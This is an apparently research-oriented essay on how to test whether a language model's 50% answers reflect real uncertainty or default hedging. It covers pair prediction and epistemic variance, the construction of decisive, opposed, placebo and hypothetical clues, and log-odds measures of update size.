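Let q be the true probability of y for one question. Two independent answers are both y with probability q². If the model is calibrated on pairs, its probability for two answers of y is the average of q² over this question and all the others it can't distinguish from it. That probability also equals p(y) × p(y given y). The model's probability for a single y, p(y), is the average of q over the same questions. The formula therefore gives the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the variance of q.

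If a model has no information about which of two possible answers to a question about a fixed fact is right, it gives each a probability of 0.5. Seeing a reliable source's answer removes the uncertainty, so p(y given y) is 1 and the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the model is certain that a coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't change its probability for another, so p(y given y) stays at 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The variances for Ann and Ben, who had seen two and forty tosses of their coin respectively, fall between 0 and 0.25.

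| What lies behind the 0.5 | p(y) | p(y given y) | V(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fact that the model doesn't know | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ann's evidence (one head in two tosses) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Ben's evidence (twenty heads in forty) | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| A coin that the model knows to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a uniform prior, the variance after n evenly split tosses is 0.25/(n + 3), so it shrinks as the weight of the evidence grows.

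The variance also limits how far off the model is likely to be. Suppose a model calibrated on pairs gives each coin in a group a 50% chance of heads, with a variance of at most 0.0005. Then at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. Johnson and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the true probabilities arise.

### Why an ordinary chat model doesn't qualify

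The proof assumes that the model is calibrated on pairs, but the usual training of a chat model doesn't ensure this. For a chat model, p(y given y) just describes how the model responds when the prompt already contains an answer.

If a chat model knows that a coin is fair but raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8 after seeing "heads" in the prompt, the formula gives a variance of 0.15, three times Ann's. If the model lowers the probability to 0.3 because it avoids repeating itself, the formula gives −0.1, which is impossible for a variance. Johnson and colleagues saw some negative values in their image models and added a penalty during training to discourage them. A default hedger that reports 0.5 both times gets a variance of zero, the same as an expert on a fair coin, so a tester looking for default hedging can't treat a low variance as a sign of knowledge.

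Reformatting ordinary training data would not solve the problem. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to questions with numerical answers, proves that if the training data contain only one answer per question, the model can estimate its total uncertainty but can't divide it into the two kinds. Tuning on human preferences may make the problem worse, since Kadavath and colleagues warned that models trained this way would be less well calibrated than the purely pretrained models they had studied.

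The pairs are easy to collect when several experts can label the same scan, or when a small model can learn from repeated samples of a larger one. But Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. An election also happens only once, and many of the questions for which people want a clue test are about such one-time events.

### The digits of π

Johnson and colleagues tried the method on language by training a 19-million-parameter model from scratch on pairs of statements about the digits of π. A typical request was "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The answers were true statements chosen at random, for example that the digit was six, that it was even, or that its name had three letters. Requests covered early digits more often than later ones. Every request therefore had several correct answers, and the model also didn't know many of the later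 digits.

The model's confidence in a statement y is p(y), the probability it gives y, divided by p(y given y), the probability it gives y after being shown y as a candidate answer. Confidence equals 1 when the model's probability for the statement matches the true one. For a model that is calibrated on pairs, one minus the average confidence is an upper limit on how often it makes a statement that the true source would never make.

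For example, the model had not learned digit 2506. It gave the statement that this digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N a probability of about 0.002, which rose to 0.024 after it had seen the same statement, giving a confidence of 0.09. The probability of the statement that the digit is even rose from about 0.025 to 0.048, giving 0.53. These values make sense, because one of the ten possible digits is seven and half are even. The statement that the digit's name has five letters got 0.28, and three of the ten digits have five-letter names. But two statements that the digit was six got 0.25 and 0.29, well above 0.1, so either the model gave six a higher probability than other digits or seeing those statements raised their probability too little.

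Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the predicted limit. Filtering by confidence produced error rates similar to or lower than those from filtering by the model's probabilities or by agreement among its samples. But even this small model, trained on exactly the right kind of pairs, was not perfectly calibrated on them, because its confidence was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Values just above 1 usually belonged to correct statements. Values rarely reached 10,000 or more, and when they did, the statement was usually malformed.

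Researchers can check the variance more directly with image labels, because many people can label the same picture. Johnson and colleagues used a set in which more than 50 people had labelled each image, and compared their models' predicted variance with the actual squared error in the predicted shares of labels. The better of their two models predicted 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, predicted 0.014, but the actual figure was 0.053.

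### Work since 2024

The mathematics of pair prediction has developed further than its use in language models. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extended it from two independent answers to any number and tested the result on images. More answers give a fuller picture of how the true probabilities vary. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) both developed ways to estimate how far a classifier falls short of this kind of calibration, but neither is about chat models.

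Nobody seems to have published a replication of the In-Context Learning Test on a current chat model. The most similar method for language models puts the model's earlier answers back into the prompt and measures how strongly later answers depend on them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and evaluated it on questions with short answers. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted it to code, along with a method based on entropy. They treated two programs as the same answer if they behaved identically. They describe the link between uncertainty and correctness as strong in their abstract but as a "weak negative correlation" in their list of contributions, so this is limited support at best.

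Other researchers have looked for epistemic uncertainty without showing the model an answer. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, note that only a few methods for language models explicitly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their method looks in a model's activations for signs that it relies on the supplied text, understands it and answers honestly. This may be the more promising direction, given how far the linear probe outperformed copying on LLaMA 7B, but it requires access to those activations and some labelled examples.

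*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) reversed the procedure by removing a passage that contained the answer. In 43.8% of 400 cases, a model that had answered correctly with the passage gave varied answers without it. In another 13.5% it kept giving the right answer, presumably from memory, and in 10.2% it gave the same wrong answer every time. The remaining cases fitted none of these patterns. The consistently wrong cases are a problem for the In-Context Learning Test, because Ahdritz and colleagues applied it only where the model was visibly unsure, and in these cases the model's answers showed no sign of its ignorance.

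Models also vary widely in how often they are visibly unsure. On the business, economics and medical questions in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was completely certain of its first answer about 90% of the time. Some other models, including Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B, were completely certain only 20% to 30% of the time.

### Copying out of habit

A bare answer such as "1912" contains no reasoning for the model to check, so the model can only repeat it or not, and it may repeat it for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The maths hints did contain working, and Kadavath and colleagues' model gave lower confidence scores when that working was wrong.

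One possible reason is that training text is repetitive. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that ordinary text contains many exact repetitions of words and phrases, and that adding exact copies to training sequences makes it easier for models to learn from their context. A model trained on such text would probably learn to give a higher probability to a word it has just seen, whether or not the word is evidence for anything. This would fit Pythia's behaviour and the surprisingly good results with random tokens.

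Models can also copy a wrong answer from the prompt when they already have the right one. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) gave misleading passages to three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When a passage led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty tended to fall. A tester who saw only the copying would wrongly conclude that the models hadn't known the right answers.

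*From Copying to Composition* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same answer by reusing an example in the prompt or by combining separate pieces of information. To tell copying from reasoning, the experiment uses invented words whose endings follow rules given in each prompt, arranged so that copying the nearest example produces a different ending from combining the rules. A tester can apply the same principle to the portrait by giving a clue that doesn't contain the answer. A report of titanium white in the lowest layer of paint need not mention a date, so a model can't copy "after 1900" from it.

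## How to build decisive clues when nobody knows the answer

A tester can build a decisive clue without knowing the true answer, as long as they know what the clue would imply if it were true. Perhaps nobody knows when the unsigned portrait was painted, but a pigment chemist can say what titanium white in its lowest layer of paint would imply about the date. The tester can therefore invent a laboratory report that finds titanium white there, show it to the model, and compare the model's answer with the date the report supports. The real portrait doesn't have to contain titanium white, because the test measures how the model responds to the report.

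### What makes a clue decisive

Whether a clue is decisive depends on the question, the source and what else the model has read. A report that the portrait contains titanium white settles whether it was painted after 1900, but is little help in deciding whether it was painted after 1950. The same report would be useless if the model had also read that a restorer scraped the canvas bare in 1960 and repainted it.

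The source matters because a clue can't be much more reliable than whoever reports it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, give the exact calculation for a puzzle with two urns. A share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue. Someone draws a chip from one urn and reports its colour truthfully with probability q. The likelihood ratio of a report of "red" is then

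[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

The numerator is the chance of hearing "red" if the chip came from the red urn, and the denominator is the chance if it came from the blue one. With p at 0.99, showing the model a red chip directly gives a ratio of 99 to 1. If the model instead gets a report of "red" from someone who is right 99 times in 100, the ratio drops to about 50 to 1.

Before running anything, the tester should write down the question, the background the model will read, the source, and the source's reliability. A reasonable standard for "decisive" is a ratio of 99 to 1 after accounting for all of these.

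There are at least five ways to build such a clue.

| Construction | Example | Can it support either answer? | Is the clue true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed clues | Two invented reports about the portrait | Yes | At most one is |
| Checkable certificate | 8051 = 83 × 97 | Usually not | Yes, and the model can verify it |
| Constructed world | A red chip from one of two urns | Yes | Yes, within the puzzle |
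| Later event | A news report of an election result | No, only the actual outcome | Yes |
| Hypothetical clue | "Suppose the laboratory found titanium white" | Yes | The tester doesn't claim so |

### Opposed clues

Opposed clues are two invented reports of equal strength that support opposite answers. The tester shows each report in a separate conversation. A model that is really uncertain should move towards the answer that each report supports. The test works for almost any question, including those nobody will ever settle, and it reveals a model that drifts towards the same answer whatever it reads.

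Matching the strengths takes some care, because the opposite of a decisive clue is often weak. Suppose, as before, that laboratories would report titanium white in 99 of every 200 portraits from after 1900 and in 1 of every 200 older ones. They would then report no titanium white in 101 of every 200 later portraits and 199 of every 200 older ones. Such a report favours the earlier date by only about 2 to 1, so a credence of 0.5 in the later date should fall to about 0.34. The tester needs a different clue for the earlier date, such as an 1887 sale catalogue that contains an engraving of the portrait.

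Putting both clues in one prompt would defeat the purpose. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and it gave a credence of 0.96. When they added 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements to the prompt, the credence fell to 0.51. If the statements were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the credence at 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a credence of 0.74 by combining the first credence with a separate estimate based on the new evidence. A tester who saw only the 0.51 could easily take it for a hedge.

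The weakness of opposed clues is that at least one is false, and the tester presents both as fact. Some people will object to deceiving a model. The deception also creates a practical problem, because a model that suspects a clue is made up may have good reason not to change its answer.

### Certificates that a model can check

A certificate lets the model check the answer without trusting anyone. For example, a model that is unsure whether 8051 is prime can multiply 83 by 97, get 8051, and conclude that 8051 is not prime. A false certificate makes a useful control. The pair 87 and 93 works well because their product is 8091, which is close to 8051 and has the same last digit. A model that accepts this pair is relying on the tester's word or checking carelessly, so its response to the true pair is much less informative.

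Software can check certificates too. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a certificate for a harder problem. The certificate lists two factors of a number n and a third number whose cube leaves a required remainder when divided by n. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies both conditions. If Lean accepts the certificate, the factorisation is correct no matter who supplied it.

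The number 8051 is too easy for an actual test because current models can factor it themselves. A test number should be too long for the model to factor, but its factors should be short enough for the model to multiply. A larger limitation is that a tester who has the factors already knows the answer. Certificates therefore suit questions that are hard for the model, and are good for trying out the method before using it on questions that are hard for everyone.

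Certificates also tend to exist for only one answer. *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) writes the claim that n is composite as "there exist a and b, both greater than 1, with ab = n". One such pair proves the claim, but no single pair can prove that n is prime, because that requires showing that no such pair exists. Showing that 8053 is prime by plain division means trying all 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians have shorter certificates for large primes, but to check them the model needs to understand some number theory, which is much harder than multiplication.

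For some questions the imbalance can't be removed. The same paper proves that if a sound proof system could settle every question of some type, a computer could answer them all by listing proofs until it found one that settled the question at hand. No computer can do this for the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a program stops, the number of steps it takes is a simple certificate, but no sound system can certify every program that runs forever.

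The drawback of certificates in the clue test is that they usually can't serve as opposed clues. The tester can see whether a model moves to "composite" when it should, but has no equally simple way to see whether it would move to "prime". A model that habitually answers "composite" whenever it sees a multiplication would look honest on the true pair. The tester can catch this habit with the false pair, since a failed factorisation should leave the model's credence almost unchanged. To test the other direction, the tester has to fall back on testimony that the model must trust, such as a report that the number passed a reliable primality test.

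### Constructed worlds

In a constructed world, the tester states all the relevant probabilities and can therefore compare the model's answer with an exact correct one. Urn puzzles are the usual choice. The tester can write them to support either answer, and they involve no deception because the prompt presents them as puzzles.

Results from Arnold and colleagues suggest that current models handle the arithmetic well. They tested ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model computed a probability from a chip, judged how far to trust another participant's report of a second chip, and combined the two. Nine combined the evidence correctly to within rounding, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made sizeable errors.

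The reports were true 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't give this figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 put the reporter's reliability at exactly 0.5, which makes a report uninformative, in 73% of sessions. Claude Opus 5 never did so in 1,320 sessions. Almost no answers in any configuration fell just above 0.5, so Arnold and colleagues interpret the exact 0.5 as a separate decision not to judge the reporter rather than as extreme distrust. A tester can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating the source's reliability, as Li and colleagues did in their coin experiments. They told the model that independent checks had found the source accurate 95% or 55% of the time.

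Urn problems are a limited test because they are so different from the questions people care about. A model may have learned to apply Bayes' rule whenever it sees urns and chips, yet still hedge by default about portraits or elections. Good results on urns show that the model can update, but they provide little evidence of how it handles other questions.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have learned the result of an election that took place after its training data ended. The tester asks who won, then adds a news report of the result and asks again. Unlike an invented report, this clue is true, and anyone can verify it.

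In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) built 1,613 pairs of this kind from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They treated each new user comment as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the preceding week, and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. The model answered once with the question alone and once with the article's title and headline added. The models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, tended to revise their forecasts less than the human forecasters did.

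Most of these articles are partial clues because they change the odds of an event without settling whether it happens. Some may not be clues at all. When Yuan and colleagues checked 20 pairs by hand, only 90% of the articles were both relevant and newer than the question. A tester who wants a decisive clue should choose a report of the outcome itself.

Dates cause most of the trouble with this method. Yuan and colleagues did not know when their models' training data ended, so they used only questions posted after October 2023. They also told the models which date to treat as today and instructed them to use nothing later. That instruction may not be enough. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, argue that models inevitably use later information when researchers test them on past events. If a model has already learned who won, its first hedge wasn't due to ignorance,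 and the news report gives it no new information.

Dropping such questions is safer. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose training cutoff falls after the question's estimated starting date. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs can look like better forecasters than they are, because many events were already under way while their training data was still being collected. News articles also need careful dating. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) dates each article by when a web crawler collected it, because the dates listed in the articles ranged from 1995 to 2029.

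Even with the dates right, history provides a decisive clue only for the answer that turned out to be true, and that is often the same answer from one question to the next. Only 15% of the 500 forecasting questions in *The Corroboration Illusion* resolved "yes", so a model that leaned towards "no" after any news at all would seem to respond well on most of them. The method also can't test open questions, so the tester has to assume that the model hedges on them for the same reasons as on settled ones.

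### Hypothetical clues

The tester can avoid deceiving the model by asking it to suppose a piece of decisive evidence instead of presenting the evidence as fact. For example, the tester could ask, "Suppose the laboratory found titanium white in the lowest layer. How likely would it then be that the portrait dates from after 1900?" The tester can choose evidence that supports either answer, and the model doesn't have to trust a source.

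The prompt should ask the model to suppose a piece of evidence, not the answer itself. If the prompt says "Treat the portrait as dating from after 1900", a model that answers "after 1900" has only followed an instruction. Li and colleagues include such instructions in their coin experiments. The firmest tells the model to treat the probability of heads as exactly some figure "regardless of any observations". An ideal reasoner would give that figure infinite weight, since no number of tosses could change it.

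A supposition can also change a model's stated estimate while barely changing its predictions. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to assume a rate of heads, its stated estimate for the next hundred tosses largely followed that rate, but the probability it gave to H as the next letter in the sequence moved only about a tenth as much as the assumed rate did. After the model had written out sixteen imagined tosses, the next-letter probability followed the assumed rate almost fully. A tester using a small model may therefore want to let it work through the supposed case before measuring anything other than its stated answer.

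If a model hedges because firm claims about real things seem risky, a hypothetical case may remove that risk. The model could answer firmly about the imaginary laboratory report, then go back to 0.5 when given a real one. The tester can check for this by giving the same clue once as a hypothetical and once as a report.

### Checking what a clue implies

The tester might be wrong about what a clue implies, and on a question nobody can answer, the model's response won't reveal the mistake. Someone else should check the clue, preferably without seeing the hard question. For the portrait, the checker reads only the laboratory report and answers the easier question of when someone could have applied this layer of paint. If several checkers independently answer "in the twentieth century or later", the clue supports the date the tester thinks it does.

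Checkers can also estimate the clue's strength by judging how often such a report would turn up among portraits from after 1900 and how often among older ones. Another language model can do this, as long as it doesn't know what result the tester expects. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar precaution. It removes the current probability from the evidence summary before a model estimates how likely a new piece of evidence is, so that the existing forecast doesn't influence the estimate.

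People should then check a sample of the model's judgements. *OracleProto* (2026) reports such a check for a related task, in which GPT-6.1 Sol looked for search results that revealed facts from after a cutoff date. The model flagged 137 of 10,000 results. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results it had passed. This is a good record, but it is still compatible with about 30 missed leaks among all the results the model passed.

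A placebo clue needs the opposite check, to confirm that it implies nothing about the answer. Testers can use a standard from *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), in which a grading model is instructed to give a text the lowest score if its later information is irrelevant and "would not change a forecaster's probability estimate at all". That model is also given the correct answer, which testers don't have for an open question, but people can often judge relevance without it.

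The model under test should also answer the easy question, in a separate conversation. If it can't say when titanium white came into use and doesn't change its answer after the laboratory report, the reason is that it didn't understand the clue.

### What happens when researchers vary the evidence

Kim and colleagues compared different kinds of evidence more thoroughly than most. They took science questions, trivia and school maths problems that came with supporting passages, and mostly used GPT-4 to write altered versions of the passages. Models then gave their best guess and a probability that it was right. The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy on the science questions.

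| Passage shown | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67% | 0.925 | 73% |
| Original | 0.943 | 84% | 0.986 | 92% |
| About half of the original's sentences | 0.928 | 77% | 0.948 | 82% |
| Original plus false versions of half its sentences | 0.945 | 85% | 0.977 | 91% |
| A false version of every sentence | 0.827 | 57% | 0.875 | 68% |
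| The right answer, reached by luck or a vague memory | 0.835 | 85% | 0.902 | 88% |
| A passage from another question | 0.714 | 53% | 0.861 | 70% |

The original passages raised confidence, and half a passage raised it less, as partial evidence should. The false versions made almost no difference alongside the original. On their own, they lowered accuracy by several points but confidence by only two to five.

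That small drop is hard to interpret because the models gave their confidence in their current guess, which could change. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when every step in the passage was false, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%, presumably because it had adopted the wrong answers. A clue test should therefore ask for the probability of the same claim each time, such as "the portrait dates from after 1900".

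The false passages were also not strictly opposed clues. GPT-4 was told to write incorrect but relevant sentences, not evidence for a particular wrong answer. In one worked example, a passage about anaerobic bacteria is rewritten to name *Staphylococcus aureus* as the cause of athlete's foot. The new passage is false, but it doesn't clearly support any rival answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conflicting evidence is incompatible with the right answer, while some only makes it harder to reach.

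They also wrote pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in reliability. Gemini 1.5 Flash's confidence depended most on the source, averaging 0.981 after a passage from an authoritative source and 0.822 after one from an anonymous post or a private individual. It differed less between detailed and vague passages (0.976 and 0.944), recent and older findings (0.965 and 0.917), and experiments and casual observation (0.974 and 0.933). The model's accuracy was almost the same with authoritative sources (86.5%) as with the less reliable ones (85.5%). It seems to have taken the answer from either kind of source and lowered only its stated confidence when the source was less reliable.

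The discount did not appear in the probabilities that the models gave to the words of their answers. By that measure, Gemini was slightly more confident after the weak source, at 0.955 versus 0.944. A tester checking whether a model notices unreliable evidence would therefore get different results from the two measures.

Passages from other questions lowered Gemini's confidence far more than that of the two GPT models. On the science questions, Gemini's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.554. When the passages came from a completely different field, all the measures moved closer to their values with no passage. So a tester who used a cooking passage as the placebo for a laboratory report would probably underestimate how much a report on an irrelevant detail of the portrait can move the answer. All these models are several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than the choice of comparisons.

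### A protocol for one question

The full test asks one question under seven conditions. For the portrait, they might look like this, with invented but plausible likelihood ratios.

| Condition | Text added | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | Nothing | None |
| Decisive clue for after 1900 | The laboratory found titanium white in the lowest layer of paint. | 99 to 1 for the later date |
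| Decisive clue for 1900 or earlier | An 1887 sale catalogue contains an engraving of this portrait. | 99 to 1 for the earlier date |
| Partial clue for after 1900 | The canvas bears a supplier's stamp that is twice as common on portraits from after 1900. | 2 to 1 for the later date |
| Partial clue for 1900 or earlier | The laboratory found no titanium white in the lowest layer. | About 2 to 1 for the earlier date |
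| Placebo clue | The laboratory measured the portrait at 61 by 46 centimetres and photographed the back. | 1 to 1 |
| Unreliable assertion | An anonymous comment under a photograph of the portrait calls it "obviously twentieth-century". | Close to 1 to 1 |

1. **Fix the clues first.** Have independent checkers judge what each one implies, and write down the likelihood ratios before the model sees anything. The ratios determine how far the answer should move. Li and colleagues likewise fixed seven predictions about larger models before running them.

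2. **Get the first answer in a fresh conversation.** Give the model the museum's catalogue entry and ask for the probability that the portrait dates from after 1900. If the model answers only in words, record them, then ask for a number.

3. **Start a new conversation for every clue.** Repeat the catalogue entry and the question, with the clue on a line of its own. The model's earlier answer should not be in view, and neither should any other clue. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant, and the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule the order shouldn't matter. Even material that nobody meant to be persuasive can be a problem, and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) treats ordinary reading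 and research during a task as a possible cause of changed beliefs.

4. **Keep the source the same.** Apart from the unreliable assertion, the reports should come from similarly trustworthy sources and have a similar length and tone. Don't add personal details. Arnold and colleagues found that merely describing a reporter as left-handed or tall made models more likely to set the report aside. One version of GPT-5.6 did this to 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% from people described as white, although the evidence was the same.

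5. **Repeat and reword.** Ten samples of each of three wordings would take 210 conversations for the seven conditions. At least one wording should ask for the probability of "1900 or earlier", so that a preference for high or low numbers shows up. The wordings without a clue also provide a noise floor, which is how much the answer varies for no good reason. If three of them give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, a movement of 0.05 after a clue means very little. Li and colleagues used each model's own noise floor in this way when they tested whether two of its answers were equivalent.

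6. **Test comprehension separately.** In new conversations, ask the model what each clue implies without mentioning the portrait.

7. **Record every answer.** For each conversation, keep the full prompt, the model's version and settings, the stated probability, the wording of any hedge and any reasoning that the model shows. Convert the probabilities to log odds, but keep the original numbers, because answers of exactly 0.5 may have a different cause from answers of 0.48 or 0.53. Count refusals and unreadable replies separately instead of dropping them or entering them as 0.5. Arnold and colleagues got a refusal in 54% of their sessions with Claude Fable 5.1, and an average over the remaining sessions would have hidden this completely.

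## How large the update should be on a single question

A model that hedges by default doesn't change its probability after a decisive clue, so a tester can spot it without arithmetic. Most models change theirs somewhat, and the tester then has to decide whether a change from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, is large enough. The tester could compare the change with one calculated from probabilities fixed by the test's design, one calculated from likelihoods the model itself supplies, or the change informed people make after the same news.

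### Probabilities fixed by the design

The simplest design uses a yes-or-no question and a source of known reliability. Suppose the question is whether a portrait was painted after 1900. The prompt states that an archivist says yes, and that she is right about such questions 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. Her report is 95/5, or 19, times as probable if the portrait was painted after 1900 as if it wasn't. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 before the report should move to 0.95, and one that gave it 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) should move to odds of 19 to 4, or about 0.83.

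These targets are exact only if the model uses the 95% figure. If the prompt only describes her as an experienced archivist, accuracy estimates of 90% and 99% could both be reasonable, so the tester has a range of acceptable answers instead of a single target.

| Credence before the report | Source right 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
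| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

If a model initially gives the later date a probability of 0.5, any answer between 0.90 and 0.99 after the evidence is acceptable. The acceptable range is much wider, from 0.32 to 0.84, for a model that starts at 0.05, so a tester should choose questions on which the model starts near 0.5.

The range reflects what the tester doesn't know about the model. The model should still give one number, because only its average estimate of the source's reliability matters for a single report. If it assigns equal probability to every figure from 90% to 99%, the average is 94.5%, and its probability for the answer should move from 0.5 to 0.945.

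Recent models can do this arithmetic when the prompt gives them the numbers. In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, the nine configurations that handled the evidence well had a median error below 0.0001 in log odds when they updated on the first chip. Claude Haiku 4.5's median error was 0.17, and its final answer missed the correct update by more than 0.25 in 20% of sessions. Near a probability of 50%, an error of 0.25 is about 6 percentage points. The prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule, so these results don't show whether they would do so without being told.

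The models differed much more when they had to judge for themselves how reliable the reporter was. The true figure was 0.8. In sessions where the models did not disregard the report, Claude Sonnet 5 put the reporter's reliability at 0.76 to 0.79 on average, Claude Opus 5 at 0.86 to 0.92, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.93 and gpt-5.6-terra at almost 1. If such a reporter had dated the portrait, a model starting at 0.5 could have ended anywhere from 0.76 to nearly 1 and still have updated correctly given its own estimate of the reporter's reliability.

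A vague warning does little to narrow this range. When Arnold and colleagues told the smaller OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort, that the reports "are not always accurate", its average trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77 in the sessions where it judged the reporter. But the share of sessions where it treated the report as worthless rose from 34% to 72% for reporters described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white.

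Giving the model a track record worked better. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored the model's stated trust and told the model after each round whether the report had been true. The same model's trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over twelve rounds. Its revisions followed the formula that Ann and Ben used for their coin, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.77 for a reporter who has been right in nine of eleven rounds. The larger OpenAI model and Claude Sonnet 5 also ended between 0.74 and 0.80.

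By that formula, though, a source needs 98 correct reports in a row to reach a reliability of 0.99. For a decisive clue, it is easier to state the reliability, explain how it was established, and ask the model separately whether it accepts the figure.

The design also includes questions for which the correct update is zero. A report about the portrait's date has no bearing on whether the sitter was a doctor, so the model's answer to that question should stay the same. This seems worth checking, because the seven models tested on *AGM-Bench*, a set of 2,400 invented reasoning problems, usually accepted new information but also systematically changed beliefs that the information did not affect.

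### Comparing updates in log odds

Since a clue of given strength adds the same amount to the log odds from any start, a tester can express each update as a share of the correct one:

share of the correct update = (log odds after − log odds before) / log likelihood ratio

Suppose the archivist's report, which warrants an update of 2.9 in log odds, moves one model from 0.5 to 0.90 and another from 0.2 to 0.70. Both models moved about 2.2 in log odds, so each made roughly three quarters of the correct update. This share is zero for a default hedger and above 1 for a model that overreacts.

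However, this scale magnifies small differences near 0 and 1. Before rounding, a reported 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, a span of only 0.04 in log odds, while a reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, a span of 1.1. If a model starts at exactly 0.5 and reports 0.99 after a 99-to-1 clue, rounding alone means its update could be anywhere from 91% to 115% of the correct size. An answer of exactly 1 has infinite log odds and would make any average that included it unusable.

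Testers often treat every answer above 0.99 as 0.99 and every answer below 0.01 as 0.01. This keeps the numbers finite but can make a correct update look too small. A model that starts at 0.8 and receives a 99-to-1 clue should end at about 0.997. If the tester caps that at 0.99, the model appears to have made only 70% of the correct update.

It's better to avoid targets near 0 or 1 where possible. If a model starts near 0.5, a 19-to-1 clue should move it to 0.95, where rounding matters much less. The 99-to-1 clue is still useful for checking whether the model moves at all, but the 19-to-1 clue is better for measuring how far it moves. For answers that are near 0 or 1, the tester can ask for odds ("one chance in how many that this is wrong?") and take the median over repeated samples.

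### The model's own likelihoods

For most evidence, nobody can state a likelihood ratio with much confidence. Imran and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the ratio from the model under test, whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

One of their categories is novelists. The text ends with "My favourite author is", and the candidates, which they call classes, include Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. A piece of evidence might be "I prefer reading subtle irony." In separate runs, they read off three things from the probabilities that the model gives to words:

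1. The prior is the probability of each author's name before the model has seen the evidence.
2. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence after a sentence naming that author as the favourite.
3. The posterior is the probability of each name after the evidence.

They compare authors in pairs, because the list of possible authors has no end and the rest of the list cancels out of a ratio. For evidence x and two classes c₁ and c₂, the two quantities are

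expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to the names Austen and Dickens, and rates the remark about irony as eight times as probable from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of Dickens. The expected update is log 8, or 2.1. If the remark makes Austen's name only 2.5 times as probable as Dickens's, the observed update is log 2.5, or 0.9, less than half the expected size.

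The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many such cases. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write material for ten categories, which gave 6,460 combinations of a pair, a piece of evidence and an opening conversation. Ten small pretrained models from five families had coefficients from 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally scored higher.

The slope of the line through the same points was much further from ideal, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48. It would be 1 if observed and expected updates were equal.

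A model's updates can correlate strongly with the expected ones and still be half the right size, because correlation ignores scale. If the expected updates are 1, 2 and 4 and the observed ones are 0.5, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1 even though every update is half the correct size. Correlation shows whether a model responds more to stronger evidence, but a clue test also needs the slope, which measures how much more. At a slope of 0.48, a 99-to-1 clue would raise a model's probability from 0.5 to only about 0.90, and at 0.30 to about 0.80.

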